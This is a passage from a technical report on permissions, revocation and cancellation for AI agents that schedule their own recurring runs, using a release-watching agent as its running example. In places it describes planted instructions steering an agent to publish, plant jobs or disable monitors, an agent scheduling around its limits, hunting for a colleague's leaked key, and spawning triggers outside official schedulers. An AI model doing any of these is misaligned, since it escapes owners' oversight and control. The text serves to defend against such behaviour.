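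A credential vault at least keeps the user's long-lived key away from the model, so a planted instruction can't make the agent send it to a stranger. *AI Identity* describes a vault that gives the agent only a reference to the credential, then makes the request itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. Self-hosted agents often have much weaker separation. Maloyan and Namiot describe OpenClaw and Hermes as single processes that run under the owner's identity, with messaging, memory, scheduling and the command line inside one boundary.

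### Exchanging for a new token at each run

The runtime can instead obtain a new token when the job fires. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes such an exchange in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The agent has an identity there, and a parent record called a blueprint holds the credentials for it. When the user is present, the exchange works as follows:

1. The user signs in to an application, which sends the user's token to the blueprint.
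2. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra and receives a token tied to this agent.
3. The agent sends both tokens to Entra and asks for access to one resource on the user's behalf.
4. Entra checks that the tokens belong together and issues an access token for that resource.

At 5:40 on Saturday the user is asleep and can't supply a new token for step 3. For background work, Microsoft lets the agent present a refresh token along with the blueprint's token. This design therefore also stores a token on Monday, but the refresh token can't open the logs by itself. Entra has to issue a new access token first and can refuse to do so, and a thief would also need the blueprint's credential.

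An agent identity can't show the user a consent screen, so an administrator has to approve permissions on the blueprint. The agent identities created from that blueprint can inherit them. If a deployer uses one blueprint for several jobs, an agent that only needs to read logs may therefore also get permission to publish.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) adapts the exchange to recurring jobs. The owner signs a "standing delegation" that names the agent, the maximum scope, the interval and a final expiry date. The agent can't use this document as a credential. Before each run, the runtime uses it to create a short-lived credential with a scope suited to the task and a reference to the owner's current rules. If on Wednesday the owner forbids reading customer data, the new rule applies to Thursday's run without another approval. Kaul and colleagues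 describe a benchmark for the system but report no results from it.

Short-lived credentials are also less useful to a thief. A ten-minute token stolen at a random moment has five minutes left on average, while a seven-day token has three and a half days, about 1,000 times as long.

An exchange reveals the user's removal only if the authorization server has a record of it. If the administrator disabled the user's account, Entra should refuse the exchange. If the administrator only deleted the user from the project's member list, Entra may still issue a token, and the project's server has to reject it. A deployer should test both cases before relying on the exchange.

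### Giving the agent its own identity

An agent can also act under its own permissions instead of a user's, and Microsoft calls such agents autonomous. An administrator grants the permissions to the agent's identity beforehand. When the job starts, the blueprint obtains a token, which the agent exchanges for another whose subject is the agent. The project's records therefore name the agent and no user. An agent that needs a mailbox or a chat channel can have its own user account, which has no password and accepts only tokens from this exchange.

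The user's removal on Friday has no effect on this agent. That suits a job that belongs to a team, such as backup monitoring, which shouldn't stop because the person who set it up has left. But the release watch would keep sending summaries of private logs to a former member. To prevent that, the runtime would have to check the recipient's access as well as the agent's. A colleague without access to the logs could also ask the agent to read them. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permission levels.

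| Event on Friday | Stored user token | New delegated token for each run | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user loses access | The run fails if the server checks current rights; otherwise the token works until it expires | The exchange or the project's server refuses, depending on which one knows | The job continues |
| The user changes role | The old role may persist, or a broad token may gain the new role's powers | The new token can reflect the new role, within the agreed scopes | Nothing changes |
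| The user revokes consent | Renewal stops, but issued access tokens may still work | The next exchange fails | Nothing changes until an administrator withdraws the permission |

A new delegated token for each run fits the release watch best, because the user wants the logs for personal use and should lose access to them when leaving the project.

### Work that continues after revocation

Revoking a user's token may not stop everything it authorised. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of a task that puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation, because the queue accepted the message before the token was revoked.

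One proposed remedy gives each grant of authority a version number. Revocation retires the current number, and every service that could carry out an action must then reject further work under it. In a small test suite, a late scheduled action was still accepted in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the number. It was rejected in four runs with a barrier at the receiving end, including one after a restart. The tests used no real providers, so they support the method's logic but don't show that today's services have such barriers.

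Shutting down everything the task touched would also be wrong if a worker serves another user who still has access. Zhu and Wang let such a worker continue only after the runtime ties its work to that other user's authority. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule in VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

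Credentials that expire unless renewed need less coordination. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a protocol in which a descendant agent's authority lapses within a fixed time after its parent stops sending signals. The run that creates a scheduled job normally ends within minutes, so something else would have to send the signals. The runtime could do this for as long as the user's approval is valid.

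A permission can also become outdated before anyone revokes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authorization decay" and gives the example of a token that remains valid after its task is complete. If version 5.0 appears on Thursday, the release watcher doesn't need to keep its access to the logs until Monday. The runtime should withdraw the permission when the job ends, even if it hasn't expired.

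### What Claude Code may do with nobody present

If a run needs approval at 5:40, the runtime can leave it waiting, refuse the action, or let a program decide. Security engineers say a system "fails closed" when it refuses an action because it has no valid answer.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's cloud tasks act as the user, so their code changes carry the user's GitHub identity and their Slack messages come from the user's linked account. In April these tasks ran without approval prompts. A cloud run in a new session now normally starts in auto mode and can pause for an answer, for example when an action matches a rule that requires asking.

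In these runs, Claude treats a stored prompt as an assignment but not as approval, because the trigger shows only that an authorised session on the account saved the text earlier. Claude therefore can't take "I approve publishing version 5.0", written on Monday, as consent on Saturday.

The prompt can still widen what the run does by directing Claude to push code outside the `claude/` branches. Anthropic previously required users to enable unrestricted pushes for each repository where they wanted them. It now refers users to GitHub's branch rules, which apply to the run through the user's connected GitHub access. If the user can bypass a rule, the run can too, so a project administrator's scheduled task may be able to push to a branch closed to most members.

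In Anthropic's Claude Code, scheduled tasks on the user's own computer carry earlier approvals forward. The user can set a permission mode for each task, and a task without one uses the user's general settings. Rules in the user's settings file that allow an action also apply to scheduled runs. An approval saved months ago for supervised work may therefore let a scheduled run act without asking.

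"Always allow" answers from a trial run also carry over to later runs, with two exceptions. For a file edit in the task's folder, the answer affects only that session, so the user has to change the task's permission mode to allow these edits in later runs. Some outside tools require a person's answer at every call and offer no "always allow" option, so a scheduled task stalls whenever it calls one of them.

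### Limiting a run to what its task names

A scheduled run should get no more permissions than the run that created it. Otherwise, an agent could schedule its way around its own limits. This narrowing of permissions as work passes from one run to another is called attenuation. Preferably, the later run gets only what the stored task names. If *P* stands for a set of permissions, the rule for a user's job is

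*P*(later run) = *P*(scheduling run) ∩ *P*(user now) ∩ *P*(stored task).

On Monday, the user's session can read logs, change code and publish, but the task lists only reading logs, so each check gets only that permission. If the user becomes an administrator on Wednesday, the task gets no new permissions. After the user is removed from the project on Friday, they have no permissions there, so the intersection is empty. The same rule applies when a check schedules a retry, so no run in the lineage can have more permissions than the run that scheduled it.

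In OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token, as *AIP* (2026) points out. Macaroons are an alternative that lets the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. The issuer computes a signature *s*₀ from a secret key and the token's identifier. Each added condition *c* produces a new signature from the previous one:

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁), *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂).

Here *H* is a keyed hash, a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. Suppose *c*₁ is "build logs only" and *c*₂ is "before 16 November". The later run receives both conditions and *s*₂ but neither *s*₀ nor *s*₁. It can add another condition but can't remove the date, because it would need *s*₁ to produce a valid signature. The service knows the secret key and repeats the calculation to check the token.

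The attenuation rule prevents a run from widening its permissions but doesn't determine which ones it should have. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which a model selects scopes to match the task. If the parent run can publish, the model could mistakenly give that permission to a run that only needs to read logs, without breaking the rule. The approval request should therefore list the scopes when the user creates the job.

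South and colleagues recommend basing permissions on resources, such as files and web addresses, because ordinary software can enforce such permissions exactly. For example, software can enforce "Read this project's build logs", but a model would have to interpret "Use them only to judge how close the release is" because it describes a purpose. They suggest having a model translate the user's wording into structured rules for the user to review.

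### How L3M limits child agents and their programs

L3M, the Amazon researchers' runtime, applies attenuation to agents and to the programs they write. Each agent has a grant that records which directories, code branches, network hosts and other resources it may use. A person writes the first grant, and no agent can issue one to itself. When an agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each authority in its grant, and every operation on files or the network requires the matching token. L3M shows the model only the tools its tokens cover. A planted instruction may lead the model to try publishing, but without permission to publish it has no publishing tool to call.

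To start a child, an agent requests a specific grant of permissions. L3M checks the request against its record of the parent's grant. If any part is wider, L3M refuses the whole request instead of trimming it, so the parent learns that the child won't have what was requested. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts. For longer chains, they prove the looser bound that a descendant's grant stays within the first grant plus the branches and mail access that belong to its ancestors. A person can still widen a grant later.

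An agent can also turn a repeated procedure into a program and use it as a tool. The program declares what kinds of access it needs, and the compiler rejects it if it uses any others. For example, a program that counts unfinished items in source files needs only to read files. When a program runs, it receives only tokens from its author's grant. A release watcher could write a program to search build logs, but that program couldn't publish unless the watcher already could. Eisenach and colleagues prove parts of this protection, but they rely on argument and tests for the overall claim that a malicious program stays confined.

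A misled agent can still misuse whatever its grant allows. Credentials for outside services need their own limits. For example, L3M signs requests to AWS, but AWS controls what the account may do. If an action is irreversible and no token restricts it, a second model reviews the agent's request first. If the two models can't agree and no person is present, L3M rejects the action by default.

### The release watcher's permissions for the week

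The user can allow the release watcher to read build logs for seven days without giving it any power to publish.

| Permission | Setting |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own, acting on the user's behalf |
| Build logs | Read only, for this project, until after the 09:00 run on Monday 16 November |
| Token for each run | Ten minutes, issued when the run starts |
| Changing code, restarting builds, publishing | Not allowed |
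| Messages | To the user only |
| If a run needs a wider permission | Stop that action, notify the user once and continue the permitted checks |

On Thursday at 02:10, the watcher finds that the build for version 5.0 failed because a test server didn't respond. Restarting the build would probably help, but the job has no permission to do so. The watcher should report which build failed, which permission it lacks and that it hasn't restarted anything. The runtime should record the report so that the 02:20 check doesn't send another. The watcher should not look for other credentials, such as a colleague's key that appears in the log.

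The user replies at 08:00 and approves one restart. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test for this situation, in which the original action must stay blocked and the later approval must trigger a fresh check of whether the action is allowed. A colleague may already have restarted the build by 08:00, so the agent should read the current log before acting. The approval covers only one restart, so it gives the remaining checks no new permissions.

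At 5:40 on Saturday, the project's server refuses the log request because the user is no longer a member. The runtime withdraws the log permission and sends the user a notice that contains nothing from the logs. The runtime can still check the public releases page. If the agent's process crashes and another replaces it, the replacement needs a new grant before it can act with the user's authority. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* also requires, in a related test case, that the unfinished commitment remain visible, so revoking a permission doesn't hide that someone is still waiting for an answer.

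### What strict permissions cost

Strict permissions can stop useful work when nobody is there to approve a request. In *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, a post on a Google developer forum, jld describes waking up to find that the coding agent Antigravity had been waiting for permission to use outside tools. jld could find no way to approve a group of them in advance. One complaint isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, but even a small chance of a missing permission on each tool call can stop a long job often. If a nightly job makes 20 tool calls and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of needing a missing permission, the job will stop on about one night in three.

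A blanket approval would prevent most of these failures by removing the protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that frequent requests for reauthorization push users towards such broad grants, while too few leave outdated authority in place. A deployer can reduce failures in narrower ways:

- **Test the permissions in advance.** When the user creates the job, the runtime can obtain a token for each scope and make a harmless request with it. It can repeat the test at 17:00, while somebody is still available to fix an expired login.
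- **Approve specific read-only tools.** A job that reads logs every night can have standing permission for that tool and still need approval to restart a build.
- **Offer a safer route.** L3M's reviewing model can suggest its file-search tool in place of a general command, which lets the agent do the same search without further review.
- **Set a deadline for waiting.** *Testing Agentic Service Systems* requires a held action to have a condition for resuming, a deadline and a rule for what happens afterwards. The request to restart a build could lapse at noon.
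- **Allow time to repair a connection.** If a GitHub connection is missing or expired, Claude Code's cloud service skips the affected task's runs for up to 72 hours and resumes if the user reconnects. After that, it turns the task off.

Reporting a blocked action matters as much as blocking it. Anthropic marks a cloud run "Succeeded" if its session ends without a reported failure, even when a blocked network request kept Claude from doing the work. The details appear only in the transcript. A runtime that fails closed should therefore report blocked tasks separately from completed ones.

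## Listing, checking and cancelling what an agent has scheduled

After Saturday's notice about the build logs, the user may decide to end the release watch. To do so, they need to find every trigger the agent has set and confirm that each one has stopped. Products differ in how much they show the owner (the person responsible for the agent's jobs), and some actions that appear to stop a job only hide it.

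### The record each trigger needs

The runtime should create a record when it accepts a trigger and update the record after every run. At 12:05 on Wednesday, the record for the basic release watch, without the build logs, could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger and lineage | Trigger 1 of lineage 1; no other live triggers |
| Creator run | The user's chat, Monday 9 November, 09:04 |
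| Originating request | "Tell me when version 5.0 is out" |
| Exact prompt | The full text that the user approved on Monday, from "Read the project's releases page" to "Do nothing else" |
| Approval | The user, Monday 09:06; no changes since |
| Next firing | Wednesday 12:10, then every ten minutes until Monday 16 November, 09:00 |
| Permissions | Read this page, message the user, delete this job |
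| Budget left | 702 of 1,008 runs; about $56 of $81 |
| Results | 306 runs: 305 found no new release and one failed (Monday 15:10, page did not load). Latest version found: 4.9. Messages sent: none |

Recording the creator run matters most for triggers that no person asked for. If the job allowed retries, the record for the 15:12 retry would list the 15:10 check as its creator, with the same lineage number and originating request. Without those fields, the owner would see the job with no explanation of where it came from.

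The results should include what each run found, because an agent may send no notification for several reasons. In Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, a reviewer had ChatGPT watch a GitHub repository for critical security updates. No notification came for the first few days, and on the fifth day ChatGPT reported a major patch. The reviewer writes that no new code had appeared before then, but ChatGPT, when asked about the delay, said the repository had received minor patches that didn't warrant a notification. The reviewer could have used a log of the versions found at each check to see which account was right.

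### What owners can see and do

| | ChatGPT's Scheduled page | Claude Code's tasks in a session | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the list shows | Current tasks and their schedules | Each task's ID, schedule, prompt and next run | Enabled jobs, with their schedules and latest status |
| Past results | On the page and in the task's chat | In the session's transcript | A searchable run history |
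| Controls | Pause, resume, edit, delete | Cancel by ID or by asking Claude | Disable, enable, edit, run, remove |
| What the list omits | Codex automations; copies that other people made | Tasks in other sessions, on the desktop or in the cloud | Disabled jobs, unless the owner adds `--all` |

ChatGPT's page is the simplest of the three, but it doesn't cover copies of the owner's task in other people's accounts. If the owner shares a task, each recipient can create a separate copy. OpenAI says that deleting the shared link doesn't delete those copies, so a faulty prompt can keep running after the link is gone.

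Claude Code spreads its schedules over several lists. The CronList tool covers one session, so an owner with five sessions open has to check five lists. The desktop app lists tasks on the computer and in the cloud on a separate page. According to Anthropic, CronList shows a self-paced loop's pending wake-up as a one-shot task, so an owner who looks only for recurring tasks would miss the loop.

OpenClaw keeps the most detailed history. Its *Manage automations* separates the status of the work from the status of the whole run. If the release watcher found version 5.0 but couldn't send the message, the work would count as "ok" and the run as "failed". Intentional silence has its own label, so the owner can tell "nothing to report" from a lost message.

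According to OpenClaw's *Automations (cron)*, OpenClaw keeps that history for seven days, with at most the newest 2,000 entries of each kind per job. A job that runs every minute would reach the entry limit in about 33 hours. By default, OpenClaw also deletes the sessions of completed isolated runs after 24 hours, so on Friday the owner could read a summary of Wednesday's run but not the session itself.

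The search function covers job names and descriptions but not stored prompts. After an attack, an owner who searches for the address in the planted health-check job would find nothing if the address appears only in the prompt, and would have to open each job to check.

None of the guides for the three products describes a lineage number or a remaining budget for each job, so a deployer who wants those fields has to add them.

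### Stopping a loop in Claude Code

A background session in Claude Code keeps running without a terminal window. The user can attach to it to read or type, then detach. Detaching closes the view but leaves the work running, according to Anthropic's guide to these sessions. The effect of each action depends partly on the kind of task.

| Action | Self-paced loop | Fixed-interval loop or other recurring task |
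|---|---|---|
| Detach from a background session | Continues | Continues |
| Press Esc while the loop is waiting | Stops | Continues |
| Close the terminal of an ordinary session | Stops, and doesn't return when the user resumes the session | Stops, but returns on resume unless it has expired |
| Type `/stop` in a background session | Stops with the session | Stops with the session, but may return on resume |
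| Cancel the task by its ID | Stops | Stops |
| Set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` | Stops firing | Stops firing |

Typing `/exit` ends an ordinary session but only detaches from a background one, and the user can type `/status` to see which kind is open. Pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt also detaches. Anthropic says a self-paced loop keeps running after this only in version 2.1.295 or later, so users who learned on an older version may expect the keystroke to stop the loop.

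Pressing Esc cancels only self-paced loops. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* says that tasks the user set up by asking Claude remain until someone deletes them, and that fixed-interval loops run until someone cancels them or seven days pass. A user who types `/loop 10m` and later presses Esc may think the release watch has ended, even though the next check will run within minutes.

Ending the process from outside can fail too, because a supervisor program restarts any session that was started in the background and exits unexpectedly. If the user moved the session to the background, the supervisor marks it as stopped instead.

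The `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON` setting stops existing tasks and removes the scheduling tools and /loop. It covers only tasks that belong to sessions, so desktop and cloud tasks need their own controls. An environment variable normally affects only programs that start after it is set, so the owner should restart any open session and confirm that /loop is gone.

Other products have similar traps. Deleting the chat behind a ChatGPT task pauses the task but doesn't delete it. Nous Research says Hermes can stop a run in progress without changing the job's schedule, so the next run still happens. In OpenClaw, removing a job also requests cancellation of its active run, but the owner should check the history to see whether the run stopped. OpenClaw handles old sessions more cautiously than Claude Code does. Archiving a session disables its jobs, and restoring the session doesn't turn them back on.

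### Triggers outside the official scheduler

A scheduler's list of jobs shows only the triggers that the agent made through that scheduler. An agent with command-line access can start a program that loops forever, as Ash did in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, or add a job to the computer's own cron. It can also create a recurring job in an outside service. The owner has to check each place separately.

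| Place | How to check | How to stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Background shell processes | `/tasks` in Claude Code; the operating system's process list | End the process; run the agent in a container that the owner can shut down |
| The computer's own scheduler | On Linux, `crontab -l` for the agent's account and `systemctl list-timers --all` | Delete the entry; run the agent under an account that can't add any |
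| Outside services | Scheduled workflows, webhooks and email rules in each connected account | Delete the job there; give the agent read-only access |
| Heartbeat checklists | Read the whole checklist | Delete the entry; control who can write to it |

When the process behind a background session stops or restarts, Claude Code carries the session's background shell commands over to the next process. Deleting the session ends them. The owner can prevent Claude from starting such commands by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS=1`. *Environment variables*, a list of Claude Code settings, describes this setting separately from the switch for scheduled tasks.

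OpenClaw also has several ways to start a run. The owner can switch off its scheduler with `OPENCLAW_SKIP_CRON=1`, but its Gmail watcher has a separate switch. OpenClaw gives instructions for starting the agent from the computer's own cron, which doesn't depend on OpenClaw's scheduler. Newer versions can keep a heartbeat's checklist in a private note attached to the job. The commands that list and display jobs don't print this note, so the owner has to open it with `openclaw automations scratch`.

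Revoking an agent's token may not stop a job it scheduled in an outside service. For example, a scheduled workflow that the agent added to a GitHub repository can run with credentials that GitHub issues to the workflow.

To find triggers missing from the list, the owner can pause every listed job, leave the agent alone for an hour, and then check for model calls, new processes and network traffic. Any model call in that hour came from something not on the list. An hour won't catch a weekly job, so the owner still needs to check the places in the table.

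### A test procedure

The owner can run these tests before giving the agent real work. The tests need a web page on a server the owner controls, because the server's log records every visit independently of the agent. The test job fetches the page once a minute, and an unrelated control job fetches a second page. In ChatGPT, where the shortest interval is an hour, the same tests take much longer.

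| Test | What to do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Ask the agent to set up the test job | The record shows the exact prompt and next firing, and the log shows a visit at about that time |
| Cancel | Cancel the job while a run is in progress | The runtime reports what happened to that run, and no visits follow in the next ten minutes |
| Restart | Restart the runtime and then the computer, and resume the old session | The job stays cancelled, and no late catch-up run occurs |
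| Exhaust a quota | Create a job with a limit of five runs, and tell it to replace itself on the fifth | The log shows exactly five visits, the runtime refuses the replacement, and the owner gets a message |
| Revoke a token | Put the page behind a login, and revoke the job's token between two runs | The server refuses requests once the token's stated lifetime is over, the history shows a failure, and the agent tries no other credential |
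| Stop a lineage | Create a recurring job whose runs schedule follow-ups, and stop the whole lineage with one action while a run is active | The active run ends, no trigger in the lineage remains, and the control job continues |

Confirming that a self-paced loop has been cancelled takes a longer wait. Claude can choose a delay of up to an hour, so ten minutes without a run proves little. The restart test needs to include resuming the session, because that is when Claude Code restores recurring tasks. If the tester only restarts the computer, a dormant task could look cancelled.

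After the token test, the owner should restore the login and watch again for the job to run. If an owner disconnected GitHub to stop one of Claude Code's cloud tasks, reconnecting it within three days for another purpose could restart the task. Revoking a job's access is separate from cancelling it, and the owner must cancel the job to end it for good.

The lineage test is the hardest to pass. If the owner deletes the recurring job at 15:12 while one of its runs is still active, that run can schedule a follow-up at 15:13 and the lineage continues. To prevent this, the runtime has to first refuse new triggers from the lineage, then delete the pending ones, stop the active runs and check the list again.

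None of the three products' guides describes a command that does this. Ending a Claude Code session stops all its scheduled tasks, and archiving an OpenClaw session disables the jobs tied to it. Both are partial substitutes, because a lineage can spread over several sessions. If the agent has no lineage command, the owner can switch off the whole scheduler, stop the active runs and delete the unwanted jobs before switching the scheduler back on. This would also stop the control job, so the agent would fail this test, but the owner would have a reliable emergency stop.

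### Whether the agent should manage its own triggers

There is a strong case for letting an agent cancel its own job when the job has a clear end. The release watcher is the first to detect that version 5.0 is out, and it can then cancel all later checks. When an OpenClaw run removes its own job, the run continues, so the agent can still deliver its final report.

An agent may cancel a job that the owner still needs. It could mistake a test version for the final release, or follow a planted instruction to switch off a backup monitor. As with an expired job, the owner might not notice for months. Anthropic lets Claude list, create, edit and pause desktop tasks, but the user has to press a button to delete one. A task that Claude pauses keeps its settings and is shown as paused in the list. This protects a backup monitor less, because it sends no alerts while paused.

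Editing is riskier than cancelling, since an edited job can do something new under an old approval. Some edits are useful, such as updating the address when the releases page moves or checking less often over a weekend when nothing is likely to happen. But an attacker would also want to plant a new address. The runtime could let the agent run a job less often, end it sooner or give up a permission, within limits the owner has set, and require approval for any other change. The limits need to include a minimum frequency, because a backup monitor that checks only once a year could miss a failure for months.

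A person can also ask the agent to manage jobs, and the runtime then has to verify who is asking. OpenClaw lets an administrator do this from its authenticated control page, even for jobs that someone else created. Each operation gets a single-use permission that expires after 60 seconds, and OpenClaw logs the result. A message from a chat channel gets no such permission, even if its sender ID matches the administrator's.

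The agent should be able to delete its own release-watch job after reporting version 5.0, provided the runtime keeps the record and notifies the user. If the agent asks to cancel a backup monitor, the request should go to the owner, and the checks should continue until the owner agrees.

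## Judging whether a self-scheduling system is still a tool

Some arguments that AI systems are safe apply only to systems that answer a query and then stop. For example, a company might assess a chatbot on the assumption that it does nothing until a person types. Adding a scheduling tool later makes that assumption false, even though the model is the same. Even an owner who can list and cancel all of the release watcher's triggers needs to know whether such an assessment covers it. Calling the watcher a tool is useful only if the owner can tell from the label which safety arguments still hold.

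### What the original arguments assume

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI, expected a future AI to pursue a goal of its own and wanted researchers to work out how to make that goal safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that an AI need not pursue goals at all. In his account, a tool and an agent can both begin by calculating, from the data they have, which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then shows a person the result, with the likely effects and alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

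Karnofsky thought tools were safer because a person decides before anything happens, and because a program that only displays its calculations has no reason to mislead anyone. He also thought programmers could usually choose whether to build a tool or an agent. If the calculation is a separate step in the code, they can follow it with an instruction to display the result or act on it.

By this definition, an agent that edits files or emails strangers during an ordinary chat is not a tool, even if it can't schedule anything. Setting a trigger is another action of the same kind. A tool version of the 15:10 release check would display "Try again in two minutes?" and let the user decide.

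Karnofsky considered the objection that a system may need more data, and that collecting data is itself an action. He answered that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. The tool could have a small, safe set of predetermined ways to collect more, and for any other collection it would explain what data it would collect and why. People could then remove review steps one at a time, as testing showed that the system behaved as intended. This answer covers a release watcher that only reads one page. It fits less well if the agent writes notes for its later runs, because the agent then produces some of the data that those runs treat as fixed.

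Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, renamed the tool AI proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later retrospective, he replied that tool AI is not trivial and is not obviously how people should or will develop general AI. The phrase "non-self-modifying" matters for scheduling because an agent that rewrites its standing instructions between runs changes how it will behave, even if nobody retrains the model.

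Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, relied on limits to the task instead of a person's decision. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, in which agents are one optional kind of product. In his main example, a translation system takes in text, outputs text and stops. It could have more knowledge of history and chemistry than any human and still use it only to translate. Drexler saw little to gain from modelling such a service as pursuing goals across future states of the world. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a wiki entry on his report, defines an AI service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

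Drexler also wanted developers to finish and test a stable product before anyone used it. An agent that accumulates notes is less stable, because its later behaviour depends partly on notes written after the developer tested it. Drexler wrote in one heading that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, and he did not claim that services would stay bounded by themselves.

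Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related system, Scientist AI, in 2025. It would form theories that explain its observations and answer questions about them, with explicit estimates of its uncertainty, but would not act in the world. They also suggested using it as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. Such a system could estimate whether another agent's proposed trigger was likely to cause harm, but would not set triggers itself.

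Karnofsky's safeguard is that a person decides before each action, and Drexler's is that the task ends. A scheduling tool weakens both, but it weakens Drexler's more, because most agents already act without asking, whereas a session used to end when the user closed it.

### Why people may prefer agents anyway

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that people will keep moving from tools to agents, partly for economic reasons. As everything else speeds up, human approval becomes the slowest step. If a release check takes one minute and the user takes an hour to approve the next one, an infinitely fast model would shorten the cycle only from 61 minutes to 60.

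Branwen also argues that choosing actions improves a system's answers. A system gets more from the same resources if it can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and how to use its memory. For instance, a medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need.

Choosing when to check next can bring a similar gain. Suppose a project always publishes a test version 12 hours before the final release, and this time the test version appears three days into the watch. Checking every ten minutes would take 504 runs by the release. Checking hourly until the test version appeared, and every ten minutes afterwards, would take about 144. Both schedules would find the release within ten minutes, but the adaptive one would cost about $12 instead of $40.

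That saving is a good reason to vary the interval, but not necessarily to let a model vary it. A few lines of code could apply the same rule if they can detect a test version. A model's judgement is more useful when the signs are harder to define, such as a developer's remark that the release is nearly ready.

Drexler accepted that competition favours handing fast, tactical decisions to AI systems. He expected people to keep making strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed and a system that can decide well can also suggest good options. When to check next is a tactical decision, while what to watch for and when to give up are strategic. A deployer can therefore let the agent schedule its own checks without letting it change its task or extend how long it runs.

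Branwen points out that the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A user who approves almost every suggestion unread, as many Claude Code users seem to, is still in charge but gets little more protection than an agent would give.

### A fixed function with stored state

A simple model shows what scheduling adds. In each run, the system reads what it has stored, takes in something new, acts, and stores something for next time. In symbols,

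(*a*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁, *t*ₙ₊₁) = *f*(*s*ₙ, *x*ₙ).

Here *f* is the language model together with the runtime's code, and it stays the same from run to run. The stored state *s*ₙ includes the prompt and any notes, and *x*ₙ is the new input, such as the release page. The run produces actions *a*ₙ, a new state *s*ₙ₊₁ and the time of the next activation, *t*ₙ₊₁. (The formula leaves out the randomness in a model's output, which doesn't affect the argument.)

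At 15:10 on Monday, *s* contains the instruction to watch for version 5.0, and *x* is an error because the page doesn't load. The agent takes no action in the outside world, but it stores the note "Page down at 15:10" and sets *t* to 15:12. A chatbot without memory or a scheduler returns only an answer, so its *s* never changes and it has no *t*. With a fixed timer, a rule outside *f* determines *t*.

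The function can stay fixed while the system's behaviour changes. For example, a function that adds one to its input stores nothing between calls, but if ordinary software saves each result and feeds it back, the two together can count. Whether the system has a memory is therefore a separate question from whether the function is stateless.

### The same model in three arrangements

Suppose that on Tuesday a model receives the release page and the notes "Stable releases only. Last version seen: 4.9." Its possible answers and their probabilities don't depend on how the notes reached it. The three arrangements below differ in what happens before and after this call to the model.

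| | A person pastes in the notes | A fixed timer supplies the notes | The agent writes the notes and sets the timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the notes | The user | The user | The agent |
| Person who sees them before the run | The user | Nobody | Nobody |
| If the user does nothing | No run | A run at the usual time | A run at a time the agent chose |
| An error in the notes | The user may notice it | It stays the same | It may grow as the agent rewrites the notes |

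With a fixed timer, the series continues even if the user forgets about it, whereas forgetting to paste in the notes would have ended it. The user also no longer sees the notes each day, so an outdated instruction can go unnoticed. But the user still writes the text and sets the times, and anyone can work out on Monday when every later run will happen and what prompt it will receive.

A product can let an agent control its timer, its notes, or both. OpenClaw's heartbeat fires at fixed intervals, but the agent can edit the checklist. In a self-paced Claude Code loop, the agent chooses the delay while the user's prompt stays the same. Choosing the delay affects the cost and how soon the user hears any news, but control over the notes is more serious because it affects what the agent is trying to do.

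Even a small chance of error in each rewrite can add up. Suppose an agent rewrites its notes every hour, with a 1 per cent chance each time of dropping the words "stable releases only". The chance that the words survive a week of 168 rewrites is 0.99^168, or about 18 per cent. A runtime can prevent this by keeping the user's instruction in a field the agent can't edit and letting the agent update only the record of the last version seen.

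### The case that nothing essential changes

There is a strong case for regarding the release watcher as an ordinary tool. The model keeps nothing between calls and can't start itself, so every run depends on ordinary software that can block it. A trigger the model creates has no effect until the runtime accepts it. People have scheduled programs for decades, and they still consider a nightly backup a tool even though it runs unattended.

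The agent's stored state is also open to inspection. Its goal for Thursday, unlike a person's intentions, is text that its owner can read, edit or delete. Brady's Springdrift runtime saves the agent's entire state in a version-control system every five minutes by default. An operator can restore any saved state or compare two to see which facts or decisions the agent added in between.

The runtime can block every run, but only if somebody uses that power. In the release watch, the user has 1,008 chances a week to block a run and may use none of them. The model is stateless, but it is only one component of the system. A processor's adding circuit also keeps nothing after each sum, yet the computer around it can run a payroll for years.

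### The case that the whole system is a persistent agent

The opposing case is based on the whole system rather than the model alone. A goal written on Monday still directs the run on Thursday. The agent can use notes from earlier runs, recover from a crash and keep running after its user has forgotten it. In Hermes, even the model can change between runs, while the goal, notes and schedule persist.

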